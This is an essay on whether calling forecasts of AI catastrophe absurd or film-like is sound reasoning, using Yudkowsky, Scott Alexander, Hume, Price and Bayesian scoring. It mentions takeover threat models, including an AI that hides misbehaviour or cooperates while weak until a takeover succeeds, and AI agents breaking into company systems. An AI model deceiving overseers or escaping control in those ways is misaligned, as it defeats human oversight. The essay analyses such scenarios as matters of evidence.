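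Shermer (2017), in *Apocalypse A.I.*, a column for *Scientific American*, takes the comparison with fiction to show that the warning about AI is one more prophecy of doom, and puts the historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions at zero per cent. This is a better argument than a bare resemblance to fiction, because a record of failed predictions can be evidence. But nobody could ever observe a different record for predictions of human extinction, because nobody would survive a correct one. False alarms about smaller disasters would tell us more about how far to trust people who predict doom, and to use those Shermer would also have to count the warnings that proved right.

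The column's other reasons do not depend on fiction. Shermer argued that a catastrophe would require a long chain of conditions, and that AI was developing slowly enough for people to build in checks at each stage. The second claim was more plausible in 2017 than it is now. He also quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thought that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Zador and LeCun made a similar argument two years later.

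Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, draws the opposite lesson from the films. On this view, a critic who explains that computers won't become evil has answered the films but not the researchers, who themselves warn against imagining AI as a kind of person. Torres compares a misaligned superintelligence to builders who destroy ant colonies to make way for a suburb, without hating ants, and adds that such a system wouldn't need a "Terminator-like body".

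Torres is right that Shermer's remarks about evil miss the argument. But showing that the films are irrelevant does not make the danger probable, and Torres moves much too quickly from misalignment to extinction. Torres says that a superintelligence with goals even slightly different from ours could wipe us out, and compares human values to a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to the person you wanted. Thorstad's counterexample is a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but nothing to fear. Some errors in a machine's values would be fatal and others trivial, and neither example shows which kind training is likely to produce.

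### What a dismissal needs besides resemblance

Comparing a threat model to a film becomes an argument only when the critic gives a reason to doubt a step that the other side actually believes, and that reason can't depend on the film. Zador and LeCun's essay gives good reasons to doubt that machines will inherit a lust for power, but Russell's threat model doesn't assume they will. Their later replies do meet the test, because Russell's robot attacks people only if its designers leave out the safeguards and the attack is likely to work.

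The critic also has to show that the reason is strong enough for the conclusion. LeCun's case relies on three layers of protection, which are sensible objectives, later corrections and guard machines. If each layer fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if one careless company builds all three, the same carelessness may ruin them all, and the chance that all three fail could be closer to one in ten.

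## An essay of 2007 on crying "absurd"

A critic can also call the forecast absurd without mentioning films, as Marcus did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the early writer on AI danger who came up with the line about atoms, tried to explain what people are thinking when they say this in his essay *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, published on 5 September 2007. Yudkowsky argues from everyday physics and a few historical cases rather than from experiments. Psychologists have since come closer to testing the idea by studying how people judge things impossible. Yudkowsky also had a stake in the answer, since he made strange-sounding forecasts himself.

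The essay follows up a short post by the economist Robin Hanson, *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?* The columnist Ross Douthat had written that a certain future for American politics was "easy to imagine", and the blogger Will Wilkinson had retorted that it is just as easy to imagine that the Kaiser won the First World War. Hanson asked whether people overestimate or underestimate the probability of scenarios they can easily imagine. One reader replied that it depends on what has fed the imagination. If a scenario comes to mind easily because of something on television, we should trust that ease no more than we trust the television programme. (Yudkowsky gave a similar warning of his own about treating stories as evidence.)

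Yudkowsky was interested in the opposite case, where people find a scenario hard to take seriously. An AI takeover is an awkward example because it fits both cases. Films have made it easy to picture, which may raise people's estimates of its likelihood, but it resembles nothing in their daily lives, which may lower them.

### The mirror image of resemblance

Yudkowsky suggests that the absurdity heuristic is, at first glance, the mirror image of the representativeness heuristic, in that an event seems less probable the less it resembles a typical case.

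Representativeness has good experimental support. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes a study by Tversky and Kahneman that used a die with four green faces and two red ones. Each of 125 students chose a sequence and was offered $25 if it turned up in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green to the front of that sequence, and 65 per cent of the students chose it. The shorter sequence was the better bet, because it turns up whenever the longer one does. But the extra green made the longer sequence look more typical of a mostly green die.

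The essay offers no comparable evidence for absurdity. Yudkowsky finds it easy to imagine that the brain has separate machinery for detecting it, but this is a guess. His examples of events that people find absurd are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, machines thinking and the dead coming back to life. An egg that unscrambled itself would defy some of the best-tested physics, whereas a thinking machine only defied everyone's experience.

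Yudkowsky also suspects that people react more strongly when an absurd claim suggests that someone is cheating. A man who says he saw a little blue man in the street is merely odd. If he says that a little blue man will bring you a pot of gold once you hand over your wallet, you have a reason to be alarmed. Yudkowsky thought this might explain why people object to forecasts about technology with unusual force. The suggestion fits the argument over AI, where the strange forecast often comes with a request to pass a law or slow down research. Such a request is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the forecast is false.

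### When the shortcut fails

The heuristic usually works, since absurd claims, such as that an object will fall upward, are rarely true. *Seq Rerun Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, a notice for people rereading Yudkowsky's essays in order, says that it helps us identify ideas that aren't worth our time. The heuristic becomes absurdity bias when people use it to rule out strange-sounding things that have a basis in fact. Yudkowsky describes three circumstances in which this happens.

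One reason to override a sense of absurdity is that we know the underlying laws. A helium balloon rises because the balloon and its gas weigh less than the air they displace. Anyone who can compare those weights should expect the balloon to rise, however odd it seems for an object to fall upward. Yudkowsky adds the case of Lee de Forest, an American radio pioneer whom prosecutors accused of fraud in 1913 for selling shares in his Radio Telephone Company. De Forest had said that it would be possible to send the human voice across the Atlantic "before many years", and the prosecutors called his statements "absurd and deliberately misleading". Engineers sent speech across the Atlantic by radio in 1915.

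The balloon is a better example than the prosecution. Yudkowsky doesn't mention any calculation that the prosecutors ignored, and they had a reason for suspicion besides the strangeness of the claim, since a man selling shares has a motive to exaggerate.

Known laws can also need correction. Yudkowsky writes that, as far as anyone knows, no event of the twentieth century violated the conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. A commenter on the essay replied that nuclear reactions do violate the law as people understood it then, and that physicists kept it by counting mass as a form of energy. That correction makes no difference for balloons. But AI doesn't have even an imperfect law of this kind for calculating how a very capable system will behave. Russell's calculation for his coffee robot gets its result only because he gave the robot a single goal, an assumption the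 critics dispute.

The heuristic also misleads when people have abstract evidence and ignore it. Yudkowsky's example is the claim that, according to studies, marginal spending on medicine has no net effect on health. "Marginal" refers to the last part of the spending, so the claim can be true even if antibiotics save many lives. It still sounds absurd, because everyone knows that medicine cures people. Yudkowsky calls it absurdity bias when someone rejects the studies for that reason. But a person might also reject them after finding fault with their methods, and the two can look much the same to an observer. He acknowledges that people fail to take in abstract information for many reasons, but he doesn't say how to tell which one applies.

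Finally, the heuristic fails when how things look on the surface changes too much, because it relies on the future looking roughly like the present. Yudkowsky thinks that over fifty years, appearances usually change too much for that. His only example is the twentieth century in general, but his 2006 chapter reports relevant evidence about floods. A 1962 study found that people on flood plains treat the floods they have recently experienced as an upper limit on the losses they need to worry about. Dams and levees make floods rarer, which seems to give people a false sense of security, and each flood that does come is so much more destructive that the average yearly damage goes up.

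Another commenter complained that Yudkowsky had skipped the interesting question of what stays stable and for how long. Hubinger's estimate was about the next ten years, and many things do look much the same after ten years. But what seems normal in AI can change in less than a decade, since companies were selling autonomous AI systems within seven years of LeCun's exchange with Russell.

### Worse than "I don't know"?

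Yudkowsky's boldest claim in the essay is that the absurdity heuristic has "done worse than maximum entropy" over the last few centuries, and that people would have been better off saying "I don't know". Maximum entropy means giving every possible answer the same probability, as someone who knew nothing would. For a question with two answers, such as whether a forecast will come true, that is 50% each.

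To compare the heuristic with 50:50, we need a way to score forecasts. Yudkowsky explains one in another essay, *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*. The forecaster gives a probability to each possible result, and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the result that occurred.

The score uses a logarithm because probabilities multiply and scores should add. Suppose a light can flash in several colours, and you say there is a 60 per cent chance that it flashes green, and a 25 per cent chance that blue follows if it does. You have then given the pair a probability of 15 per cent. Your score should be the same whether someone marks the two predictions separately or together, and with a logarithm it is. Logarithmic scoring also gives forecasters their best average score when they state the probabilities they really believe.

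The figures below use natural logarithms, though any base would work. They omit the minus sign, so each score is a penalty and lower is better. The last column gives the share of dismissed forecasts that would have to come true before 50:50 odds scored better.

| Probability given to each forecast | Penalty if it fails | Penalty if it comes true | Share at which 50:50 does better |
|---|---|---|---|
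| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | – |
| 10% | 0.11 | 2.30 | above 27% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 4.61 | above 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 6.91 | above 10% |
| one in a million | almost 0 | 13.82 | above 5% |

Suppose a critic calls ten forecasts absurd, gives each a 1 per cent chance, and one comes true. The nine correct dismissals add about 0.1 to the critic's penalty and the mistake adds 4.6, for a total of 4.7. Someone who claimed to know nothing and said 50:50 about all ten would receive a penalty of 6.9, so the critic does better despite being badly wrong once. If two of the ten come true, the critic's penalty rises to 9.3, and the person who said 50:50 does better.

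A third forecaster knows that forecasts of this kind come true about one time in ten, says 10 per cent every time, and loses only 3.3 bits when one comes true. A defender of the essay made this comparison in the comments, arguing that if you say 1 per cent when the right figure is 10 per cent, each mistake reduces your accuracy by a factor of ten, which is much more than you gain on the nine forecasts that fail. That is correct, since the total gain on those nine is a factor of only about 2.4. But the comparison shows only that the critic was overconfident, whereas Yudkowsky had claimed that the critic would have done better to say "I don't know".

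Yudkowsky's claim could be true if more than 15 per cent of the things people called absurd happened, or if people used the word to mean a probability far below 1 per cent. He writes that the heuristic "ruled out" what happened. If that means a probability of zero, the penalty for a single mistake is infinite, and any forecaster who makes one scores worse than a forecaster who always says 50:50.

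*Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* shows how a confident theory can do worse than ignorance. Suppose someone has to predict a whole number from 0 to 99. A person who knows nothing gives each number a 1 per cent chance. A bad theory puts 90 per cent of its probability on the numbers from 0 to 9, leaving about 0.1 per cent for each of the others. If the number is 51, the theory gave it about a tenth of the probability that the ignorant person did. But the essay calls answering 50:50 to everything "the cheater's way out", because forecasters who can tell likely things from unlikely ones, even imperfectly, can beat it.

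Yudkowsky's claim is easy to confuse with a weaker one that is much more likely to be true, which is that the next fifty years may well bring something that sounds absurd today, even if nearly every absurd-sounding forecast is wrong. If a hundred independent forecasts each have a 1 per cent chance of coming true, a critic who bets against any one of them will almost certainly win, yet the chance that at least one comes true is about 63 per cent. This is a good reason not to expect a future without surprises, but we can learn little from it about whether AI catastrophe will be one of them.

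### The forecasts nobody remembers

One commenter doubted the claim about the record. The commenter wrote that Yudkowsky is surely right about the things that looked absurd a hundred years ago and then happened, but that those are "a highly self-selected sample", and a fair test would include all the predictions people made in 1900.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose people published 1,000 absurd-sounding forecasts in 1900 and 30 of them came true. We remember those 30 because they describe the world we live in, and perhaps ten of the failures because they are funny. Judging by those 40, we would think that absurd-sounding forecasts come true three quarters of the time, when the real rate is 3 per cent. A critic who gave every forecast a 1 per cent chance would receive an average penalty of about 0.15 per forecast, compared with 0.69 for giving every forecast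 a 50 per cent chance.

The commenter also recalled a list of predictions from 1900, of which maybe half had turned out right, or about as close to right as the language of the time allowed. A success rate of one half is far above 15 per cent, so it would support Yudkowsky if the predictions sounded absurd in 1900. If they sounded reasonable, the list is not evidence about absurd ones.

Hindsight may distort the record in the other direction. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter describes an experiment in which Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth gave five groups of students an account of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. They told four of the groups a different ending each and told the fifth group no ending. They asked everyone how probable each ending would have seemed beforehand. Each group that had heard an ending rated it as substantially more probable than the other groups did.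 A modern reader of old forecasts will probably likewise underestimate how strange the successful ones sounded at the time, and so may leave some off a list of absurd ideas that came true.

Neither the essay nor its critics offer a proper count, so Yudkowsky's claim about the last few centuries remains unproven. If "absurd" means a probability of 1 per cent, the claim is probably false, because many strange forecasts contradict one another. For example, if ten people each predict that a different language will replace all the others, at least nine of them are wrong.

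Later in the discussion, the same commenter separated two meanings of "absurd". It can mean that a claim sounds implausible on the surface, or that its probability is close to zero. The commenter thought surface implausibility was some evidence against a claim, but agreed with Yudkowsky that it could never by itself justify a probability near zero for a forecast about the distant future.

The gap between the two meanings is large. Suppose someone gives a forecast a 20 per cent chance before considering how strange it sounds. If false forecasts sound this strange twice as often as true ones, the estimate should fall to about 11 per cent. For it to fall to 0.1 per cent, false forecasts would have to sound this strange about 250 times as often. Someone who calls AI catastrophe absurd and means that it isn't worth considering needs a ratio like the second, or some other argument to make up the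 difference.

### The skyscraper in the desert

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had made fun of Neom, a Saudi development whose best-known part, The Line, was to be a pair of mirrored skyscrapers 170 kilometres long. He argued mainly that the idea was absurd. A reader objected, and Alexander saw the problem, since he believes in AI risk and knows that many people find it absurd. He replied in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*.

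Alexander says that every argument eventually ends in something we consider too absurd to check. Even if he had calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would still be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could test this by studying Saudi building costs, but he would then be assuming that Saudi Arabia has no secret building technology. There will always be another assumption to check, so at some point he has to trust his own judgment.

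Alexander's answer is that a writer should stop arguing at the first point where his audience agrees with him. Few of his readers thought Neom was a good idea, so he only had to point to it. That would not be enough if the audience were divided. When he was young, a friend recommended a book that claimed to prove extrasensory perception with scientific studies. He looked for rebuttals but found only people laughing at the idea, which did not help him learn what was wrong with the studies. By this rule, nobody should try to settle the argument about AI catastrophe by calling the idea absurd, because informed people disagree about it.

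Neom has gone roughly as Alexander expected. Martin (2026), in *Saudi’s NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030*, reports that the developers have put off further work on The Line until after 2030 and are redesigning it. They once hoped that 1.5 million people would live in Neom by 2030, and the target is now up to 100,000. Budget deficits and a shortage of foreign investment contributed to the decision, so the delay doesn't show that The Line was impossible to build. Neom is also only one case. Compared with a forecast of 50:50, a correct dismissal at 1 per cent gains about 0.7 points and a wrong one loses 3.9, so it takes about six successes like this to make up for one mistake.

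But agreement among readers doesn't make a belief true, and Alexander also wanted to know when to stop while thinking alone. He finds Yudkowsky's three circumstances correct but of limited use, because they apply when somebody else has already given you clear facts, and they don't help you decide whether to look for facts in the first place. He has only four "parts of a mediocre answer" to that question.

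He suggests keeping a record of predictions. If the things you give a 1 per cent chance happen a third of the time, you are dismissing ideas too quickly. Even a fairly short record can be useful, because someone whose dismissed ideas come true one time in ten has only about a 4 per cent chance of dismissing 30 ideas without any of them coming true. But a record works only for questions that get an answer, so it is no more useful for forecasts of human extinction than Shermer's tally of failed prophecies. A good record on elections and building projects is some evidence of good judgment about AI, but a sense of what is normal that works for elections may not work for a new technology.

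He also recommends listening when someone you trust asks you to think again, although he regards relying on other people as "a coward's way out". This helps only if the people you trust don't all find the same things absurd. Alexander worries that readers who already think Neom is a bad idea may count his agreement as further evidence, when he had given the matter no more thought than they had. People who worry about extinction from AI and people who laugh at the idea face the same risk, since both mostly read writers who agree with them.

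Another suggestion is to occasionally investigate something thoroughly, even when you feel sure about it. If enough people do this, someone should eventually find the absurd-sounding ideas that are true. That person would then have to convince everyone else, who would find the discovery absurd, so this remedy depends on people being willing to listen.

The most useful of the four is to ask why an idea came to your attention. If you pick a number between one and a million for no reason, you can assume that a random draw won't match it. Neom deserved more thought, because a government planned to spend $500 billion on it, and anyone who calls it absurd has to explain why a government would do that. Alexander's explanation is that the king is a megalomaniac and people are afraid to disagree with him. He admits that he normally hates arguments that explain away a belief by the motives of the people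 who hold it, and he says that they always fail.

It fails as proof that the belief is false, but it works better for judging how much weight to give someone's support for an idea. Rulers have often announced grand buildings that made no sense, so a royal announcement is weak evidence that a building is practical. A sceptic about AI catastrophe should likewise be able to explain why some people who build AI systems say the systems may kill everyone. Ball answers that the industry spreads the story itself. A commercial motive might explain what Hubinger says, since he still works at Anthropic, but it doesn't explain well what Coxon says, since Coxon resigned. The sceptic can reply that Coxon is sincere but mistaken, and would then have to say where the mistake is.

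## Hume's Indian prince and when unfamiliarity is evidence

Philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries argued about how far to distrust a strange claim, and they often used ice as an example. In *Of Probability*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke describes a Dutch ambassador who told the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes became so hard in cold weather that men walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's earlier stories about Holland because he took him for a sober, fair man, "but now I am sure you lie".

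Locke thought we have two grounds for believing what we can't know for certain: it fits our own experience, or other people vouch for it. An Englishman who hears that somebody walked across a frozen pond has both. The king had only the ambassador's word, so how far he should believe it depended on how many witnesses there were, how honest and skilled they were, whether they had an interest in lying, and whether anyone contradicted them.

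Joseph Butler, an English bishop, later used a similar example of a prince from a warm country. *Hobart's Analysis of Bishop Butler's Analogy of Religion* summarises the passage as saying that a fair conclusion from limited observation can still be false.

### Contrary to experience, or outside it

David Hume wrote in *Of Miracles*, the tenth section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, that an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost "reasoned justly" and needed very strong testimony to change his mind. Hume wanted to show that nobody should believe in miracles on the word of witnesses. The prince was an awkward case for him, because he reasoned much as Hume did and was wrong about frost.

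Hume answered that frost did not conform to the prince's experience, but was not contrary to it either. People in Sumatra have always seen liquid water in their own climate, so a frozen river there would be a prodigy. But they have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they "cannot reasonably be positive" about what happens to it there. Hume thought a dead man coming back to life was different, because nobody has observed it in any age or country.

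Critics soon called this a quibble. The prince had seen water every day and it had never turned solid, just as he had seen dead people and they had stayed dead. To say that his experience of the dead counted against a resurrection but his experience of water didn't count against ice, he would have needed to know that temperature affects water, which he didn't know.

Richard Price, a Welsh minister and mathematician who answered Hume in 1767, thought the king of Siam had overlooked a change of circumstances. If something always happens under certain conditions, that is no reason to expect it under others, and we know so little of nature that we can rarely tell which changes matter. A sensible man in the king's place would have expected the world to contain things he had never encountered, and would have asked how reliable the testimony was.

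Hume and Price disagree less than they seem to. Both would let the prince start with a low estimate and raise it on the word of good witnesses. The king of Siam was wrong to say he was sure.

### What a surprising report is worth

Price also published an essay on probability by his late friend Thomas Bayes. The modern rule named after Bayes shows how much a report should change our belief in a claim. We start with the odds that the claim is true and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

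Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and a newspaper that prints the winning number correctly 99 times in 100 reports that ticket 1,500 won. Readers rightly believe it, although the odds against that ticket were about a million to one. If another ticket had won, the newspaper would have had to make a mistake and happen to print 1,500 out of almost a million wrong numbers, a chance of about one in 100 million. The report is therefore about 99 million times more likely if ticket 1,500 won than if it lost. That outweighs the million-to-one odds against the ticket and makes the report 99 per cent likely to be true.

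Suppose the news comes from a man who has bet on ticket 1,500. He also tells the truth 99 times in 100, but whenever he lies he names his own ticket. If another ticket had won, we would still have one chance in 100 of hearing "1,500" from him, so the ratio is only 99 and the chance that he is right is about one in 10,000. Price noticed this difference and remarked that we would doubt a man who knew about such a wager but believe a stranger who didn't.

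But Price went too far when he held that an honest witness deserves the same trust however improbable the event. He imagined a witness who is right nine times in ten and reports that someone drew a black ball from a heap of 99 white balls and one black one. Price put the odds at nine to one that the ball was black. But in 1,000 draws there would be about ten black balls, of which the witness reports nine correctly, and 990 white ones, of which he calls 99 black. Only nine of his 108 reports of a black ball are right, or about 8 per cent. A lottery is different because a mistaken witness could name any of a million numbers, while a witness who is mistaken about a white ball always calls it black.

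Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is also a yes-or-no question, so the starting estimate matters. The witnesses are in a weaker position than the Dutch ambassador, too, because he had seen ice and nobody has seen an AI take over the world. Coxon, who spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus accepts that Coxon can testify to what people at those companies are thinking, but considers some of his other statements speculative or outside his expertise. On extinction, Coxon can offer only an inference, and a listener has to judge it by the steps in its reasoning. LeCun has given contrary testimony, as has Pinker (2026) in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which separates AI safety from AI doom.

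The argument over ice suggests three questions to ask before treating unfamiliarity as evidence. Both sides of the debate about AI have a good answer to each.

### Does past experience cover the conditions?

The prince had only seen water above its freezing point. He could have seen it a million more times in the same conditions without learning how it behaves in a Muscovy winter.

The sceptic's best answer is that we do have experience of powerful new technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world and still count as normal in their sense. They object to treating AI as though it were a separate species. Pointing to a surprise doesn't refute them, since they say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025)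 that powerful technologies from cars to social media have always had unpredictable effects on society.

Advocates reply that none of these technologies could improve itself. The journalist Derek Thompson writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". The blog post *AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor jump from saying that AI's effects arrive gradually to saying that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, since electricity might have spread just as slowly even if it had been able to plan.

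A record without disasters is some evidence of safety, and Laplace's rule of succession, which grew out of Bayes's essay, gives a rough idea of how much. Someone who begins in complete ignorance and sees the same result *n* times in a row should give a different result next time a chance of 1 in *n* + 2. If we count 20 general-purpose technologies and none has destroyed humanity, the chance for the next is 1 in 22, or nearly 5 per cent. If we count 10,000 inventions of every kind, it is about 1 in 10,000. A sceptic can fairly object that assuming complete ignorance makes these estimates too high, because we know a good deal about why inventions such as electric motors don't cause human extinction. The rule also doesn't determine which of the two groups AI should be compared with, and most of the disagreement is about that.

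The prince had a similar choice about what to compare ice with. It was unlike any water he had seen, but if he had watched a goldsmith's molten gold harden, he knew that some liquids turn solid as they cool. Advocates can draw a similar analogy to humans, who took over the planet from stronger animals by being cleverer. Zador and LeCun's point about evolution applies to this analogy, because humans evolved drives that a machine may lack.

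We can learn quite a lot from experience about AI that drafts letters or writes software under supervision, but much less about a machine that can do everything its designers can do, including design its successor.

### Is the process stable across the range?

Experience of one range of conditions can still guide expectations about another if the thing changes smoothly. If water thickened as it cooled, as honey does, the prince would have noticed it getting thicker on cool mornings and might have guessed that it would harden in greater cold. But Hume observed that water passes "from the utmost liquidity to perfect hardness" at the freezing point, and he thought a rational Indian would not expect this.

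The sceptic thinks AI is more like honey, which thickens gradually as it cools, than like water, which turns solid at its freezing point. LeCun's argument from gradual progress depends on AI developing this way, and Narayanan and Kapoor also expect its effects to arrive gradually.

*Contra Hanson on AI risk*, a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, accepts that the case for doom depends on a rapid gain in capability. It recalls that during the Manhattan Project the physicist Richard Feynman prevented an accident by pointing out that laboratories were storing too much uranium too close together. A stock of uranium can become dangerous with little warning. If each splitting atom sets off an average of 0.99 others, one split leads to about 100 in all, and the reaction dies out. If the average is 1.01, the reaction is about 21,000 times as strong after 1,000 rounds. The post argues that, by luck,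 no new AI ability so far has rapidly fed on itself in this way.

The ability most likely to do so is AI research. Wennerberg (2026) writes in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect an AI that can match a laboratory's own researchers in 2027. If each improvement such a system made led on average to slightly more than one further improvement of the same size, progress would speed up, and if it led to slightly fewer, progress would fizzle out. Steady progress up to that point would look much the same in both cases.

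The sceptic can fairly object that anybody can imagine a threshold just beyond what we have observed. Physicists can measure how many further fissions each nuclear fission causes, but nobody has an equally reliable figure for AI research. The possibility of a threshold makes past experience less reassuring, but it doesn't show that we will reach one. Hume called the result of a new experiment "always uncertain", which should discourage confidence on either side.

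### Should we have seen signs by now?

The prince had never seen ice, but a man in a hot country wouldn't see any even if every river in Russia froze solid, so his not having seen it was hardly evidence at all. (A real prince in northern India might have done better, because hail falls there.)

Sceptics say that people in our position should have noticed signs of the changes AI is predicted to bring. In his 2025 essay *The Rage of the AI Guy*, Freddie deBoer wrote of everyone sitting around waiting for "the AI rapture" and asked readers only to observe the world around them. That was reasonable, because a claim becomes less likely when it implies visible effects and they don't appear.

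Advocates can reply, as the prince's ambassador could have, that the signs would not appear where we are looking. *Contra Hanson on AI risk* asks why an AI would hurt its maker's revenues by misbehaving before its takeover had succeeded. Bostrom also predicted that an AI might cooperate while it was weak.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the evidence matters. Suppose the danger has a 20 per cent chance of being real. Suppose also that the probability that we would have seen AI systems seriously defy their instructions by now is 80 per cent if the danger is real and 40 per cent if it isn't. If we have seen no such behaviour, the likelihood ratio is 20 divided by 60, or one third, and the estimate falls to about 8 per cent. If we have seen it, the ratio is 80 divided by 40, or two, and the estimate rises to about 33 per cent.

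Anyone who accepts the first calculation must also accept the second. A sceptic who found the quiet of 2025 reassuring should have become somewhat more worried when AI agents broke into companies' systems in 2026, unless he had expected such break-ins anyway. LeCun's explanation, that the sandboxes were bad, implies that the break-ins were likely whether or not the larger danger is real.

The advocate has a similar problem if he claims that a dangerous AI would behave well to avoid detection. Good behaviour is then no evidence of safety, but bad behaviour isn't evidence of that particular danger either. He can solve this by adding that weaker systems, not yet clever enough to hide, would misbehave first. That is a prediction, and the sceptic can count it against him if it fails.

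### What a resemblance to films is worth

The same arithmetic applies to the science-fiction dismissal. If 20 of 100 scenarios for the future of AI are true, and half of the true ones and three quarters of the false ones resemble a film, then ten true scenarios and 60 false ones resemble a film. Someone who learns only that a scenario resembles a film should lower her estimate of the probability that it is true from 20 per cent to ten in 70, or about 14 per cent.

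She should also raise her estimate for the scenarios that don't resemble a film. Ten of these are true and 20 are false, so each has a 33 per cent chance of being true. By the same reasoning, a critic who thinks robot armies are less likely because they resemble Hollywood films should think the dull threat models are more likely.

To bring the estimate down to 1 per cent, film plots would have to be about 25 times as common among false scenarios as among true ones. No more than 100 per cent of false scenarios can resemble a film, so a large ratio is possible only if very few true scenarios do. The last column of the table gives this limit.

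| How many times as common film plots are among false scenarios | A 20% estimate falls to | Largest share of true scenarios that can resemble a film |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14% | 67% |
| 2 | 11% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |
| 25 | 1% | 4% |

Someone who grants that half of true scenarios resemble a film therefore can't use the resemblance to get below 11 per cent, even if every false scenario resembles one too. The starting figure must also not already account for the resemblance. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage. If Shlegeris has already allowed for how film-like this sounds, cutting his figure to 14 per cent would count the same evidence twice.

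Nobody has counted real scenarios in this way, but there are reasons to expect film plots to be more common among the false ones. One is that storytellers prefer drama, so forecasters who borrow from them without checking will pick scenarios for their drama rather than their likelihood. The blog post *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* argues that much talk about future technology consists of science-fiction tropes, and that people judge humanoid robots by how well they would suit the cover of an old magazine instead of by their engineering.

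Listeners also help dramatic stories spread. Hume noted that people who would reject a slightly unusual report will sometimes accept an utterly absurd one, because surprise and wonder are pleasant. He saw the same pleasure in village gossip, where two young people of equal rank need only meet twice for the whole neighbourhood to say they will marry.

The long history of alarms supports the same conclusion. Algon33's *The doomers were right* lists the usual examples, such as the fears that coffee shops would destroy the social order and that television would destroy people's ability to read, and adds that LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that the number of technological apocalypses people have expected suggests a common pattern, whatever the merits of any one of them. If people produce such forecasts whether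 or not there is a danger, one more forecast is little evidence of danger. But the usual list also includes the fear that machines would put textile workers out of work, and machines did replace a great many hand-loom weavers.

Whether witnesses have a stake in what they say also matters, as Locke and Hume both said. The technology critic Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg quotes, calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products seem more powerful, and Ball blames the industry too. Wennerberg himself presumes that the researchers are sincere. If they are, they aren't lying, but they could still have taken their scenario from science fiction.

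Two other considerations bring the ratio back towards one. Some writers read the research and ask what would follow from it, so their plots are more likely to resemble true scenarios than plots chosen only for excitement are. There is also so much science fiction that a scenario can easily resemble some story whether or not it is true. If 95 per cent of true scenarios and 97 per cent of false ones resemble a story, finding one lowers a 20 per cent estimate only to 19.7 per cent.

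The result therefore depends on how closely a prediction has to resemble fiction. "An AI escapes its makers' control" describes dozens of plots, but it is also the simplest version of the researchers' worry, so the resemblance gives us little reason to doubt it. We have much better reason to doubt a prediction that "the machines lose to a small band of heroes at the last moment", because it matches a film much more closely.

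### A rule that is nearly always right

A critic might answer that none of this matters, because people who ignore warnings of technological doom have been right nearly every time. Scott Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* describes rules with this kind of record. A security guard at a pillow shop keeps hearing noises that turn out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but the owner could replace him with a rock bearing the words "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" and get the same accuracy.

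The guard gives the same verdict whether or not there is a robber, so his verdict has a likelihood ratio of one. Suppose a second guard gets up and looks. One noise in 1,000 is a robber, and he raises the alarm for 90 per cent of robbers and 1 per cent of harmless noises. He is wrong about ten times as often as the first guard, but the owner learns something from him either way, because his alarm raises the chance of a robber from one in 1,000 to about one in 12 and his silence lowers it to about one in 10,000.

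Alexander's other worry is that experts secretly use the rock. In one of his stories, a volcano has one chance in 1,000 of erupting each year. The queen punishes honest experts for false alarms and promotes those who always say that nothing will happen. After 500 years, all her advisers are of the second kind, and the chance of at least one eruption over that period is 39 per cent. Their agreement also makes her far too confident that the volcano won't erupt, even though each is only repeating the odds she started with. Ten columnists who call AI catastrophe science fiction may likewise provide no more evidence than one.

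In *Rock is Strong*, the blogger Zvi defends the rock up to a point. A nervous guard who thinks every noise is as likely as not to be a robber would benefit from reading the rock, because the first time he does, he learns the base rate. False alarms also do harm. Zvi estimates that a doctor who tells everyone to take two aspirin might see 160,000 patients in a career and miss three cancers, while sparing thousands of healthy people needless tests. This defence works because each mistake harms one patient, and it's much less comforting when a single mistake could kill everybody.

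Zvi also doubts that the rules are as reliable as Alexander supposes, because their success depends on how broadly we define the category they reject. Someone who rejects every perpetual motion machine will never be wrong, but someone who rejects every ridiculous-sounding medical treatment occasionally will be. "Science fiction" is a similarly loose category, since it includes both faster-than-light travel and the video call in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

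Zvi thinks the professional sceptic James Randi earned his reputation by working out exactly how and why false claims were false. Hume complained about people who don't do this. He wrote that when a false prophet began to win followers in a remote province of the Roman empire, the wise and learned were content to "deride" the absurdity of his claims without finding out the facts that would have refuted them. The prophet later persuaded the emperor Marcus Aurelius to trust his forecast of a military victory.

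## Experiments in which the improbable is judged impossible

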